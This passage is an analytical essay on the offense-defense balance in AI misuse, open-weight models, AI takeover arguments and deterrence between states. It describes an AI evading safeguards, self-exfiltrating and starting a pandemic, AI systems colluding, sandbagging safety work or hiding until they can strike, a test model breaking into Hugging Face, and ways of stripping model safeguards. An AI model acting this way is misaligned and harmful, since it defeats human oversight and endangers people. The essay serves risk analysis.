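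The more damage an attack does, the harder it can be to carry out and still count as a black ball. Suppose five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive in that world. If the same five people could instead make a disease that kills billions, civilization would probably not last more than a few years.

#### How many attackers there would be

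The number of potential attackers is roughly

people who are able × share who are willing

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would be willing to use easy nukes, which would be more than 8,000 people in a world of 8 billion. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites an estimate that in 2022 only about 30,000 people had the skills to follow even basic instructions for assembling a virus. At one in a million, the expected number of willing people among them is 0.03, so there is about a 3% chance that there is at least one. If AI gave those skills to 100 million people, the expected number would be 100.

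This calculation treats ability and willingness as unrelated. It also doesn't estimate how many of the 100 would succeed, which is the number the offense-defense balance affects.

Persuading some of these people to give up would help surprisingly little, in Bostrom's view. He suggests that halving their number might cut the risk by 5 or 10%, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one attacker or thousands. Suppose the number required could be anything from 1 to 10,000, with each tenfold range equally likely. Halving the number of attackers then lowers the chance of devastation by at most

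log₁₀(2) / 4 ≈ 7.5 percentage points

By the same reasoning, a defense that stops half of all attacks would help little, while one that stops 99% could lower the chance by up to 50 percentage points.

Bostrom sees extremely effective policing as the only general protection against easy mass destruction. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones that AI monitors constantly. At $140 a person, this system would cost about $1.1 trillion a year for today's population. He says his argument gives a reason to favor more surveillance but does not settle whether it would be good overall.

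#### Hanson's missing trend

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that many people in technology believe small groups are becoming able to do more and more damage. He said he had yet to see anyone show this with data for guns, germs or hacking.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* gives figures that measure how destructive weapons have become, while Hanson asked about what small groups can do. It says one person could harm perhaps 5 people with a rock in the Stone Age, 100 with a bomb a few centuries ago and 250,000 with a nuclear weapon in 1945. But no single person could have used a nuclear weapon in 1945 without the Manhattan Project, which employed more than 100,000 people.

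Hanson's point is a good reason to doubt that the world is already becoming more vulnerable in this way. It is a weaker objection to Bostrom's hypothesis, which concerns a single future invention. Extrapolating from the size of bombs up to 1944, for example, would not have predicted the one dropped on Hiroshima.

### Amodei on biology

In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic argues that biology favors attackers. He begins by observing that mass killing requires both ability and motive, which seldom occur in the same person. Somebody who could release a plague probably has a doctorate, a promising career and a lot to lose. AI could change this by guiding a disturbed loner through the work over weeks or months. Amodei thinks that among millions of people someone will eventually want to kill as many others as possible, and that this motive "only has to materialize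 once."

That resembles the IRA's remark about luck, but it concerns whether anybody tries. He needs a separate premise about defense to argue that the attempt would do enormous damage. His reason is that pathogens spread faster than people can organize a response. He describes a mechanism and doesn't measure costs, but the mechanism fits what happened with vaccines in 2020 and 2021.

His evidence about ability is weaker. He reports that by mid-2025 Anthropic's measurements suggested AI was "perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. The largest laboratory trial of models from that period found no significant benefit for novices, although its results are too imprecise to rule out a doubling.

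Amodei thinks the best objection is that people who could use this help may never try. A biological attack could infect the attacker, takes patience, and doesn't suit the military fantasies of many violent people. He would bet that an attack won't happen immediately once many people are able to carry one out. But he considers a lack of motive "very flimsy protection", since motives can change and some terrorists are patient.

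The measures he recommends show how limited his premise is. Anthropic runs classifiers that block answers about biological weapons, at close to 5% of the cost of running some of its models. He also wants a law requiring DNA suppliers to screen orders. In a study at MIT, 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order that contained the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, the researchers used simple tricks, such as splitting orders between companies and hiding the sequences among unrelated DNA.

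Classifiers and screening are also defenses, and they cost little compared with a pandemic. If attackers had the advantage at every step, these defenses would fail too. So Amodei is arguing that defenders have a poor chance once a disease is spreading and a much better one before that. He doesn't extend this argument to all misuse. In cybersecurity, he sees at least some hope that defense can keep up with AI attacks if people invest in it.

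### Open-weight models

A company can run classifiers only on a model it controls. If it releases an open-weight model, anyone can download the trained parameters, run the model privately and remove the safeguards.

In July 2026, technology companies published an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), while some US officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Willison (2026) counted 235 signatories by early August in *Open letters about AI development*. The letter argues that defenders need models as capable as the ones attackers use, and that open models let many teams find and fix flaws.

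Amodei answered on Anthropic's website that he had never wanted a ban, but did want mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He rejected the idea that broad access "necessarily helps defenders more than attackers" and thought the opposite at least as likely. The letter describes how defenders benefit and concedes that open models carry real risks, but it doesn't compare the two, so it doesn't quite make the claim he rejected.

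The case against releasing a model's weights is that nobody can recall them, users can strip out the safeguards, and attackers will gain more than defenders. There is good evidence for the first two claims. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports tests by the nonprofit SaferAI in which GLM-5.2, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks in closed models from xAI and Google, but those companies can update their models.

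Offense dominance would support the claim that attackers gain more, but a narrower argument is enough. Saxe, in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, points out that criminals who tricked a closed model into helping them left records with its provider, which investigators could later use to learn their methods and targets. An open model on a criminal's own computer leaves no such records. In the earlier formula, this lowers *c*, the chance that a failure ends the campaign. Law-abiding defenders have much less to fear from a provider's records, so this benefit goes mainly to attackers, whichever side has the advantage overall.

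Defenders also sometimes benefit from the lack of safeguards. In July 2026 an AI model that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told Fortune (2026) that defenders in the middle of an attack can't have tools that refuse to examine malicious code. Providers of closed models could fix much of this problem by vetting security teams in advance and giving them less restricted models.

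Delangue also argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI thinks that is overstated, because a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week and a hospital can't. Delangue's argument applies better to large email providers than to hospitals.

### Can defenders use a head start?

If closed models stay ahead, their makers can let defenders use each new capability before an open model has it. In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) found that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months, and the leading open model was then the newer GLM-5.3. The two groups used different tests, so the figures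 don't show that the gap has widened again.

The gap between open and closed models depends on the skill. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across many kinds of tasks in early 2026. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, expects open models to stay fairly close in hacking, because hacking relies on coding and there is plenty of public code to train on.

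Defenders have already used one head start. In April 2026 Anthropic gave a restricted group of organizations access to its model Claude Mythos Preview through a program named Project Glasswing. Just Security reports that 11 founding partners and 40 other organizations could use the model to secure important software, and that at least one unauthorized group got access through a vendor.

Some defenders used the time well. CryptoSlate reports in *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes* that Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in its Firefox browser that April, about as many as in the previous 14 months. Smaller projects had more trouble. According to Aspen Digital, Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers. By 22 May the maintainers had patched 75, or 14%, and several had asked Anthropic to slow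 down.

A rough calculation shows how much the length of the head start matters. Suppose again that organizations install half of their outstanding patches every 55 days. If an open model arrives *L* days after the closed one, and writing a patch takes *d* days, the share of systems still vulnerable when it arrives is

0.5^((L − d)/55)

| Head start | Patch ready immediately | Patch ready after 90 days |
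|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 22% | 69% |
| 6.5 months | 9% | 27% |

With a slow patch, the extra two and a half months cut the share of vulnerable systems by more than half. Faster patching would help even more, but some systems remain open to attack either way.

Z.ai gave defenders a much shorter head start in August. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company planned to delay releasing GLM-5.3's weights by two weeks while selected security partners used the model. At the same rate of patching, organizations would fix only about 16% of vulnerable systems in that time, even if every patch were ready on the first day.

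Publishing a fix can also use up the head start. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could use public Firefox fixes that had not yet reached users to build working attacks for about $1,000 each. Even Mozilla, one of the best-prepared defenders, was exposed between publishing its code and updating its users' browsers.

#### A dangerous transition

Several warnings depend only on the claim that defenders will be late. In August 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies said that organizations had a "limited window" to strengthen their defenses, according to beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). This warning could be true even if defenders win in the long run, as they do in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model once both sides find most flaws and defenders install the patches.

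A programmer who writes as jyn makes a similar argument in a blog post about a smaller version of GLM-5.3 that can run on hardware costing $5,000 to $15,000. Closed models can find the flaws and help fix them, jyn argues, but power companies and hospitals still have to install the fixes. The programmer accepts that open models are dangerous but thinks banning the weights would be pointless, because copies would soon appear on file-sharing sites, and recommends paying for patching instead.

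*Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy research institute IAPS, makes the stronger claim that defenders can't keep pace, because attackers have stronger incentives and fewer barriers to automation. Those incentives and barriers can change, for example if the law makes companies pay for the harm their insecure products cause, so they suggest a bad few years for defenders rather than a permanent disadvantage.

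None of these estimates measures how long a head start defenders would have in biology, and AISI warns against applying its results to other skills. Half a year might be enough time to update DNA screening software, but it would not be enough to vaccinate most of the world. The argument against releasing a model is therefore stronger if the model gives real help with biological weapons.

### Will good AI stop bad AI?

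Yann LeCun, an AI pioneer who was Meta's chief AI scientist until 2025, has often argued that good people's AI will stop bad people's AI, since the good people will have more and better AI. That is a claim about the balance of power. It could be true even if offense is dominant. If defenders have *R* times the attackers' resources, and stopping an attack costs *k* times as much as launching it, the defenders can afford to stop every attack as long as

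R > k

*The AI Risk Spectrum* compares a $100,000 virus with a $1 billion vaccine, which makes *k* 10,000. Governments together have far more than 10,000 times the money of any terrorist group, so they could afford the defense. They might still act too late, because a disease can spread for months however much they spend. Their resources may also be in the wrong place, as when a national cyber agency is well equipped and a local hospital isn't. In Bostrom's story, a million well-meaning people with the same easily made bomb could not have protected a single city. LeCun's argument works where defenders can act in time, and he has mostly assumed that they can.

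Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton University give more reasons for optimism in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". They argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful. A persuasive email could be for marketing or for fraud, and only the context shows which. They would therefore rely mainly on defenses outside the model, such as email filters and browser protections. They also expect AI to help defenders, who can use it to search their own systems for flaws before attackers do. They would rather make society more resilient than restrict AI to a few companies, which they think would concentrate power and create single points of failure.

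The history of spam and Mozilla's month of repairs support their argument. But they also argue that organizations adopt AI slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. Slow adoption should reassure people who fear sudden upheaval, but it puts defenders at a disadvantage, because a hospital has to test a new security tool carefully and a criminal doesn't. Their argument is also weaker for biology, where the defenses outside the model include DNA screening that suppliers can still skip and pandemic plans that governments have not funded.

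In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed making defense win by speeding up the development of technologies that protect people without giving anyone control over them. He calls this defensive acceleration, or d/acc, and doesn't assume that defense will win without it. His examples of such technologies include air filters, early detection of outbreaks, secure software and cryptography.

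Bostrom had proposed a similar approach in 2002, called differential technological development, which means slowing down dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones. In his 2019 paper, he also recommends better air filters and disease monitoring. But he warns that this won't be enough if protection is much harder to develop than the means of destruction, or if destruction keeps the advantage even when technology is fully mature. Buterin's program therefore depends on affordable defenses existing against the worst threats. Such defenses exist for keeping messages secret, and probably for stopping many airborne diseases, but not yet for protecting cities from nuclear attack.

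### Which conclusions need offense dominance

The arguments on both sides differ in what they require and in how much support they have:

| Argument | What it requires | How its supporters defend that |
|---|---|---|
| Easy nukes | Attack is easy and protection unaffordable | They suppose it, to see what follows |
| One weakness is enough | A single success does serious harm | They mostly assume it |
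| Unknown technology will favor attackers | Offense dominance in general | They infer it from ignorance |
| AI-assisted pandemic | Defenders respond too late once a disease spreads | They give a mechanism, which COVID-19 partly supports |
| Open models leave no records | Attackers gain more than defenders from privacy | They compare the risks of open and closed models |
| Limited time to fix software | Defenders install patches too slowly for now | They can point to measured delays |
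| Good AI will stop bad AI | Defenders have enough resources and time | They argue for the resources and assume the time |
| AI as normal technology | Ordinary defenses limit most harm | They give examples, mostly from software |
| Defensive acceleration | Affordable defenses exist and people can identify them | They list candidates |

The weaker claims have better evidence and are enough to justify some precautions. If organizations need six months to install patches, it makes sense to give defenders a model six months early. Justifying lasting surveillance of everyone, or a permanent ban on a whole type of model, would require evidence that attackers will keep their advantage. Optimists who want to release every model immediately also need evidence that defenders are ready now, not just that defense will eventually win.

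### Is there a single balance to shift?

*You don't understand the offense-defense balance* (2026), an essay from the blog The Course Correct, challenges the idea of making the world favor defense. It compares enthusiasm for defensive technology with the cult of the offensive before 1914. It mainly criticizes what it calls "naive defensive acceleration", the belief that inventing better defenses is the main way to stay safe.

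The essay's central point is that each pair of opponents has two balances, one for each possible attacker. Suppose that country A must spend $3 on an attack for every $1 that B spends to stop it. When B attacks, it spends $1 for every $6 that A needs for defense. The essay multiplies the two ratios to get a "compound" balance, an idea it credits to Glaser and Kaufmann:

(3/1) × (1/6) = 1/2

This is the product of the two countries' attack costs divided by the product of their defense costs. A result below 1 means both countries have a reason to prefer attack, although A's attack on B looks unfavorable on its own.

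Now suppose that A builds a wall that brings the cost of its defense down to $1 for each $1 that B spends on attack. The compound balance between them rises to 3, which favors defense. But a third country, C, has biological weapons that it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. A's wall now keeps infected people in, so C can attack more safely, and the essay supposes that the compound balance between A and C falls to 1/50. The geometric mean of the two balances is

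√(3 × 1/50) ≈ 1/4

so the wall has made the whole system favor offense. The essay admits that nobody knows the right way to combine balances, and that a simple average may be wrong.

The wall is a contrived example, but a vaccine could have the same effect. A government that had secretly vaccinated its own population would have less reason to fear a disease it released. Missile defense raises a similar problem, because it can make a first strike look safer.

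The compound balance matters less for misuse arguments than for rival states. A city defending itself against a lone terrorist has no use for launching a biological attack, and the essay accepts that in such cases the defender is always the same side. But it overreaches in concluding from research on war that "Peace comes from statecraft rather than innovation." Encryption has protected people from thieves and spies, and spam filters have worked, without any agreement with the attackers.

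Its warning still applies to how governments carry out Buterin's program. Air filters in every country would protect possible victims as well as possible attackers, but a secret vaccine stockpile would protect only the country that owned it and might make that country more willing to attack.

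## The premise in arguments about AI takeover and rivalry between states

The attacker in misuse arguments is a person who uses AI to do harm. In arguments about AI takeover, the attacker is an AI system with goals its makers never intended, and the defender is humanity. Governments also worry that a rival will gain an overwhelming advantage from AI before they do.

### A gap in ability

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) argue that a superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Their argument runs roughly like this:

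- Companies will eventually build an AI that is better than any human at almost every mental task.
- With anything like current methods, it will end up with strange goals, and humans will be in its way.
- It will think much faster than people and invent technology they can't anticipate.
- It will therefore win any conflict with them.

Only the last two steps concern the fight. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) reviews the book and quotes its comparison of humanity to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. MIRI's *The Problem* uses an eleventh-century army instead. A modern army would beat either one whether it attacked or defended, so in Fearon's terms these comparisons are claims about the balance of power.

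A formula from *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* shows how little the offense-defense balance matters when one side is so much stronger. If the attacker has strength *a* and the defender has strength *d*, the attacker's chance of winning is

m × a / (m × a + d)

Here *m* is the offense-defense balance. When *m* is 3, the defender needs three times the attacker's strength for an even chance of winning, and when *m* is 1/3, the attacker needs three times the defender's.

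| Attacker's strength relative to the defender's | Chance of winning if defense is favored (m = 1/3) | Chance of winning if offense is favored (m = 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| Equal | 25% | 75% |
| One-hundredth | 0.3% | 3% |

Yudkowsky and Soares's argument concerns the top row, where the attacker wins under either balance. A worry about a rogue AI that controls 1% of the world's resources concerns the bottom row. That AI would have an even chance only if *m* were 100, which is extreme offense dominance. But the formula reduces strength to a single number, and a weak attacker with a sufficiently deadly disease might not need to overpower anyone.

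### Would the gap open in time?

The takeover argument still needs evidence that the gap will be that large. MIRI points out that transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and that in the game of Go, AI went from losing to the weakest professionals to beating the strongest within about a year. MIRI's minimum picture of a superintelligence is a small nation of brilliant scientists who think 10,000 times faster than humans, which amounts to about 200 years of thinking every week.

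Kraus objects that intelligence is not the same as power, and that inventing new weapons might still take a long time. Suppose that 99% of scientific work is thinking, which the AI does 10,000 times faster, and 1% is experiments that it can't speed up at all. Its overall speedup is

1 / (0.01 + 0.99/10,000) ≈ 99

so 200 years of progress would take about two years instead of a week. MIRI accepts that experiments would be a bottleneck but expects a superintelligence to need fewer of them, and to work with tiny machines or microbes that it can test quickly. Nobody has measured how far that could go. Even a hundredfold speedup would be an enormous advantage, but it would give people much longer to notice.

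The AI also has to survive until it is that strong. In a story by Yudkowsky and Soares, an AI named Sable evades its safeguards, steals a copy of itself, gains access to biology laboratories and starts a pandemic before it becomes a true superintelligence. Kraus notes that better security at the AI company or the laboratories might have stopped it at several of these steps. The offense-defense balance matters at this stage because Sable is not yet overwhelmingly stronger than everyone else.

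MIRI adds a version of the one-success argument. A superintelligence could prepare many takeover attempts at once, and "Only one of them needs to work". Simultaneous attempts avoid one problem that the IRA's successors had, since humans can't learn from one failure before facing the next attempt. But MIRI also expects the AI to hide until it can strike decisively, and more preparations are harder to hide. If each of ten plots has an independent 5% chance of exposing the AI, the chance that at least one does is about 40%. A vastly superior AI might never make such mistakes, but then it would succeed because of its superiority, and the number of attempts would hardly matter.

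Some takeover arguments don't require superintelligence. In the Cold Takes post *AI could defeat all of us combined*, Holden Karnofsky argues that AI systems no smarter than people could win by coming to rival humanity in population and resources. He estimates that the computing power used to train the first such system could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year. This is another argument about power, and it depends on the copies working together.

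### O'Keefe on temporary advantages

Tabarrok presented his evidence that the offense-defense balance rarely changes partly to answer fears of AI takeover. Cullen O'Keefe agrees that people who predict a takeover have thought too little about the balance, but gives reasons why its past stability is only limited reassurance.

The fate of conquered societies is one precedent used in arguments about AI takeover. It suggests that an AI would need an advantage only long enough to seize power permanently. But many conquerors were stronger than their victims, so their victories aren't evidence that offense was dominant.

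O'Keefe also doubts that an AI would have to defend itself against its own inventions, as human conquerors usually do. In his example, an AI poisons the atmosphere. People would need sealed buildings with their own air, while an AI that no longer relied on human workers might hardly be affected. An AI could also keep its weapons secret or design ones that humans can't operate. These are thought experiments, and the first depends on the AI having machines that can maintain its power plants and computers.

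O'Keefe's last piece of evidence is that the worst wars have become deadlier. On the graph Tabarrok used, conflicts that killed more than 100 people per 100,000 worldwide first appear after 1600 and then recur several times a century. A commenter suggested instead that wars now involve more of the planet at once. The English Civil War killed about 4.5% of the population in Britain but barely affected the global total. O'Keefe also says that even the worst conflicts have killed only slightly more than 1% of humanity, so the trend doesn't make extinction likely.

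### Slow changes and sudden ones

Tabarrok expects defenders to adapt to new weapons. One reader of his later post replied that they can adapt only if the balance shifts slowly compared with the time they need to respond. Foxes and rabbits can coexist for thousands of years while foxes evolve to hunt better and rabbits evolve to escape better, but a sudden improvement in the foxes could wipe out the rabbits before they evolved a response.

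A small calculation shows how this could happen. Suppose that attackers' tools improve by 10% a year and defenders take three years to respond to each improvement. The attackers are always ahead by a factor of

1.1^3 ≈ 1.3

which defenders may be able to live with. If AI makes attackers' tools improve ten times as fast, and defenders still take three years, the factor becomes

1.1^30 ≈ 17

The individual weapons have not changed. If AI also cuts the defenders' response time to about four months, the factor returns to around 1.3. The argument therefore requires AI to speed up attack more than defense. This is plausible when defenders have to build factories or pass laws, but much less plausible when they can update software centrally.

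The evidence for the premise is mostly analogy. The same reader conceded that foxes rarely exterminate rabbits over a large area, because the rabbits have places to hide, and thought extinction more likely in small, closed environments. The more of the Earth an AI could reach, the more the planet would resemble such an environment.

### One rogue system among many

If many AI systems have similar abilities, a rogue one won't necessarily be stronger than everyone else. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a future with one dominant AI with a fairly stable one in which many compete and cooperate. In the second future, a pessimist who thinks one rogue system is enough has to assume either offense dominance or a great many rogues. In the earlier table, an AI with a hundredth of the defenders' strength had a 3% chance of succeeding when offense was favored. At those odds, it would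 take about 24 independent attempts for an even chance that at least one succeeds.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world*, a forum post, considers whether AI systems that do what their owners want could protect people from ones that don't. It recommends several overlapping layers of defense, but it also includes what it calls the single domain theorem, under which all the other defenses fail if attackers win in one domain and that is enough for a takeover. It rates six domains, with biology strongly favoring offense, cybersecurity moderately favoring it, and most of the others uncertain. If defenders had an independent 95% chance of holding each of six domains, and losing any one meant losing everything, they would have a 74% chance of avoiding a takeover.

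The theorem is true by definition, so its relevance depends on whether any domain is sufficient by itself. For example, a terrible pandemic might not give an AI control of the survivors. The post calls its estimates speculative. It also tells a story about a rogue AI called LogiCore-7, which passes its safety tests but sets off alarms in other layers of defense, so people shut it down in time. LogiCore-7 loses and Sable wins because each story was written to support an argument, so neither is evidence about which outcome is more likely.

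The post also mentions a handicap that the formula doesn't include. Defensive AI systems have to obey the law, while a rogue one can steal money and break into computers. But defenders can openly hire people, buy equipment and call the police.

#### Whose side would the other systems be on?

Yudkowsky and Soares object to the idea of many AI systems guarding one another. They argue that people wouldn't know how to keep any of the systems on humanity's side, and that the systems might collude. Kraus thinks alignment, meaning getting AI systems to share or serve human goals, might prevent that even if it is imperfect.

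A world with millions of AI systems could have very few independent defenders, because many of the systems may be copies of one another. If ten AI systems each have an independent 10% chance of exposing a plot, it stays secret 35% of the time. If all ten are so alike that they make the same choice, it stays secret 90% of the time. Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the "AI 2027" scenario, told Luisa Rodriguez in an interview that a few companies might each run a million copies of their best systems, in which case about ten minds would decide almost everything.

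Defense can also fail because the defender's AI is too far behind the attacker's. Planned Obsolescence's *Could a company overpower nations*, by the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra, argues that people will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. The leading companies are now within months of one another. If AI starts to accelerate its own development, a lead of the same few months could become too large for any other AI to defend against. If some measure of ability doubles every year, a company three months ahead scores 19% higher on it. If the measure doubles every two weeks, a company with the same lead scores about 90 times as high.

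At that point the argument is again about power. Cotra cites as evidence today's narrow gap and a forecast of how fast progress could become. To keep the gap small, she suggests requiring companies to sell any model they use internally. She also suggests training models to obey the law rather than the company. She notes that a closer race leaves less time for safety work.

*Vitalik's response to AI 2027* discusses another of Buterin's reasons for spreading protective technology instead of relying on one dominant power, which is that a powerful AI could take over a central defense system and use it to attack. A reader answered that people deal with murder by hunting murderers instead of giving everyone body armor. Police can do that because most murderers kill no more than a few people before someone stops them, but there may be less time to stop a rogue AI.

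### Carlsmith's window for stronger defenses

In *AI for AI safety* (2025), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues that AI labor should go into making the world safer at least as fast as it goes into making AI more capable. Some of that labor would go into research on AI itself. The rest would go into more secure software, monitoring for rogue activity, and better vaccines and protective equipment, all of which would make it harder for a rogue system to gain power. Competition from ordinary AI systems would also leave a rogue one fewer easy ways to make money.

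He argues that AI labor could radically improve cybersecurity everywhere if the balance favors defense enough, and in particular if AI can mathematically prove that enough code is secure. He doesn't claim to know that the balance is this favorable.

Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AI is capable enough to greatly strengthen the world's defenses but can't yet overpower humanity. Stronger defenses would prolong this period, because an AI would have to be more capable to overcome them. So he needs defenses to hold against moderately capable AI for a while, which is a much weaker requirement than permanent defense dominance. He thinks superintelligent systems will probably also need motives that people can trust.

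He lists several ways this could fail. There may be no sweet spot, because any AI able to help this much may also be able to take over. If there is one, it may be too short, since a period of six months at one pace of progress lasts 18 days at ten times that pace. Power-seeking AI systems might quietly do bad safety work while doing good work on making AI more capable. Companies might also not bother to spend enough on safety.

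Carlsmith supports the plan mainly because AI already helps with related tasks, and because he thinks it would be foolish to give up such a powerful source of labor before seriously trying it. One reader complained that his categories describe people's worries about future AI better than future AI itself. That is a fair criticism of much of this debate, because the systems don't exist yet.

### Deterrence by sabotage

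*Superintelligence Strategy* is by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). It argues that if a country tries to build a superintelligence, its rivals have a reason to stop the project, because the country could control the superintelligence and leave them at its mercy, or lose control of it and endanger everyone.

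The paper therefore proposes mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, a name modeled on mutual assured destruction. A state that makes an aggressive bid for AI dominance can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. They might begin with spying and covert tampering, then move on to open cyberattacks on data centers or their power supply, and finally to missiles. The prospect of sabotage should deter each state from making such a bid. The paper recommends making the steps of escalation clear in advance, building data centers away from cities and allowing inspections. Because terrorists are harder to deter, it also recommends keeping advanced chips and models away from them.

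MAIM requires a particular kind of offense dominance, in which sabotaging an AI project is much easier than protecting one. The paper argues that sabotage is easier because there are so many ways to do it. Kokotajlo offers some anecdotal support. Security experts at major AI companies have told him that China has probably already penetrated those companies and could take whatever it really wanted. But stopping a model's development is different from stealing the model, which only requires copying a file once, because a saboteur has to keep a well-funded organization from repairing the damage.

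Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear program by less than three months, which suggests that sabotage might not hold back an AI project for long. If rivals could cause a three-month delay every year, a project that needs 24 months of work would take 32. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) similarly argues that deterrence would probably slow AI progress without permanently stopping it. It still calls deterrence promising, partly because a slowdown on both sides is better than a race.

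The same paper warns of military escalation. If AI projects became very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would be left, a situation it calls dangerously unstable. Carlsmith similarly notes in a footnote that better cybersecurity protects the world from rogue AI but also removes states' less aggressive ways of sabotaging one another. Anyone who wants both MAIM and much better security at AI companies has to explain how the two are compatible.

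MAIM also differs from nuclear deterrence in its timing. A country can wait to retaliate until after a nuclear attack, when there is little doubt it happened. A state planning sabotage has to act before the AI gives its rival a decisive advantage, relying on whatever evidence spies and satellites can provide. It may start a war over an ordinary research project if it acts too early, but the AI may already be able to defend itself if the state waits for proof.

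### When a stronger offense leads to war

The formula above comes from *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Daniel Bressler, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe. In their model, two identical states each decide whether to attack. If both attack at once, each has an even chance of winning.

Suppose the states are equally strong, and each values victory at 100 after the costs of the war, peace at 60 and defeat at 0.

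| Balance (m) | Chance of winning by attacking a state that waits | Chance of winning by waiting when the other attacks | When attacking is better than waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 25% | 75% | Never |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | Never |
| 1.25 | 56% | 44% | If the other is more than 44% likely to attack |
| 1.4 | 58% | 42% | If the other is more than 17% likely to attack |
| 3 | 75% | 25% | Always |

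When *m* is 1.4, both states prefer peace to starting a war. But each would rather attack than be attacked first, so moderate suspicion is enough to cause a war. When *m* is 3, they fight even if they trust each other completely.

In the model, the two states together do worst when offense has only a moderate advantage. This is because each state must spend more on weapons to deter the other as offense gets stronger, until war looks better than paying for peace forever. The paper's example is Toyotomi Hideyoshi, who unified Japan in 1590, was left with a huge, idle army, and invaded Korea two years later.

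Once war is certain, making offense even stronger can improve the outcome. The advantage of attacking first grows, and the size of the army matters less. When *m* is 1, a state that adds 10% to its forces raises its chance of winning an attack by 2.4 percentage points. When *m* is 9, the same increase adds only 0.8 points, so states spend less on weapons. Wars also take fewer battles to decide, and afterward the winner has no rival to arm against. China's first emperor conquered all the other Chinese states in nine years, ending more than two centuries of warfare.

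These gains are for the two states combined, and the losing state gets nothing from then on, so they offer little reassurance about a war between humanity and AI. The paper stresses that a voluntary union is better than conquest. Its results are proved from the model's assumptions, and its historical cases were chosen to illustrate them, so the cases don't test the results. The model also leaves out alliances and assumes that both states know the balance.

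No balance between offense and defense makes attacking worthwhile when a war would be so destructive that even certain victory is worse than peace. Nuclear retaliation may put today's great powers in that position. AI could change that if it let one state find and disable another's nuclear weapons before they were launched.

#### Acting on a belief about the balance

States act on the balance they think they face. If two governments both believe that *m* is 3, they will attack each other even if *m* is really 1/3. The paper interprets the German and French offensives of August 1914 this way. It also lists later invasions that leaders expected to be quick, including the German invasion of the Soviet Union in 1941 and the Iraqi invasion of Iran in 1980. Fearon's objection about 1914 still applies, because governments had held the same belief during decades of peace.

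Telling governments that offense wins could therefore encourage preemptive attacks even if the claim is false, especially in a crisis. In the table, raising a government's estimate of *m* from 1.25 to 1.4 lowers the level of suspicion at which it attacks from 44% to 17%. With AI, a government might strike a rival's data centers for fear that the rival is about to gain a decisive lead. Such a mistake would be easier to make than in 1914, when generals could count divisions, because nobody knows how to convert a model's test scores into military strength.

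A government that can't measure the offense-defense balance may still be able to learn what its rival is doing, which is a good argument for the inspections in *Superintelligence Strategy*. If inspections led each government to put the chance that the other was about to strike at 10% instead of 20%, waiting would become the better choice at an *m* of 1.4, even though neither had changed its view of whether offense wins.
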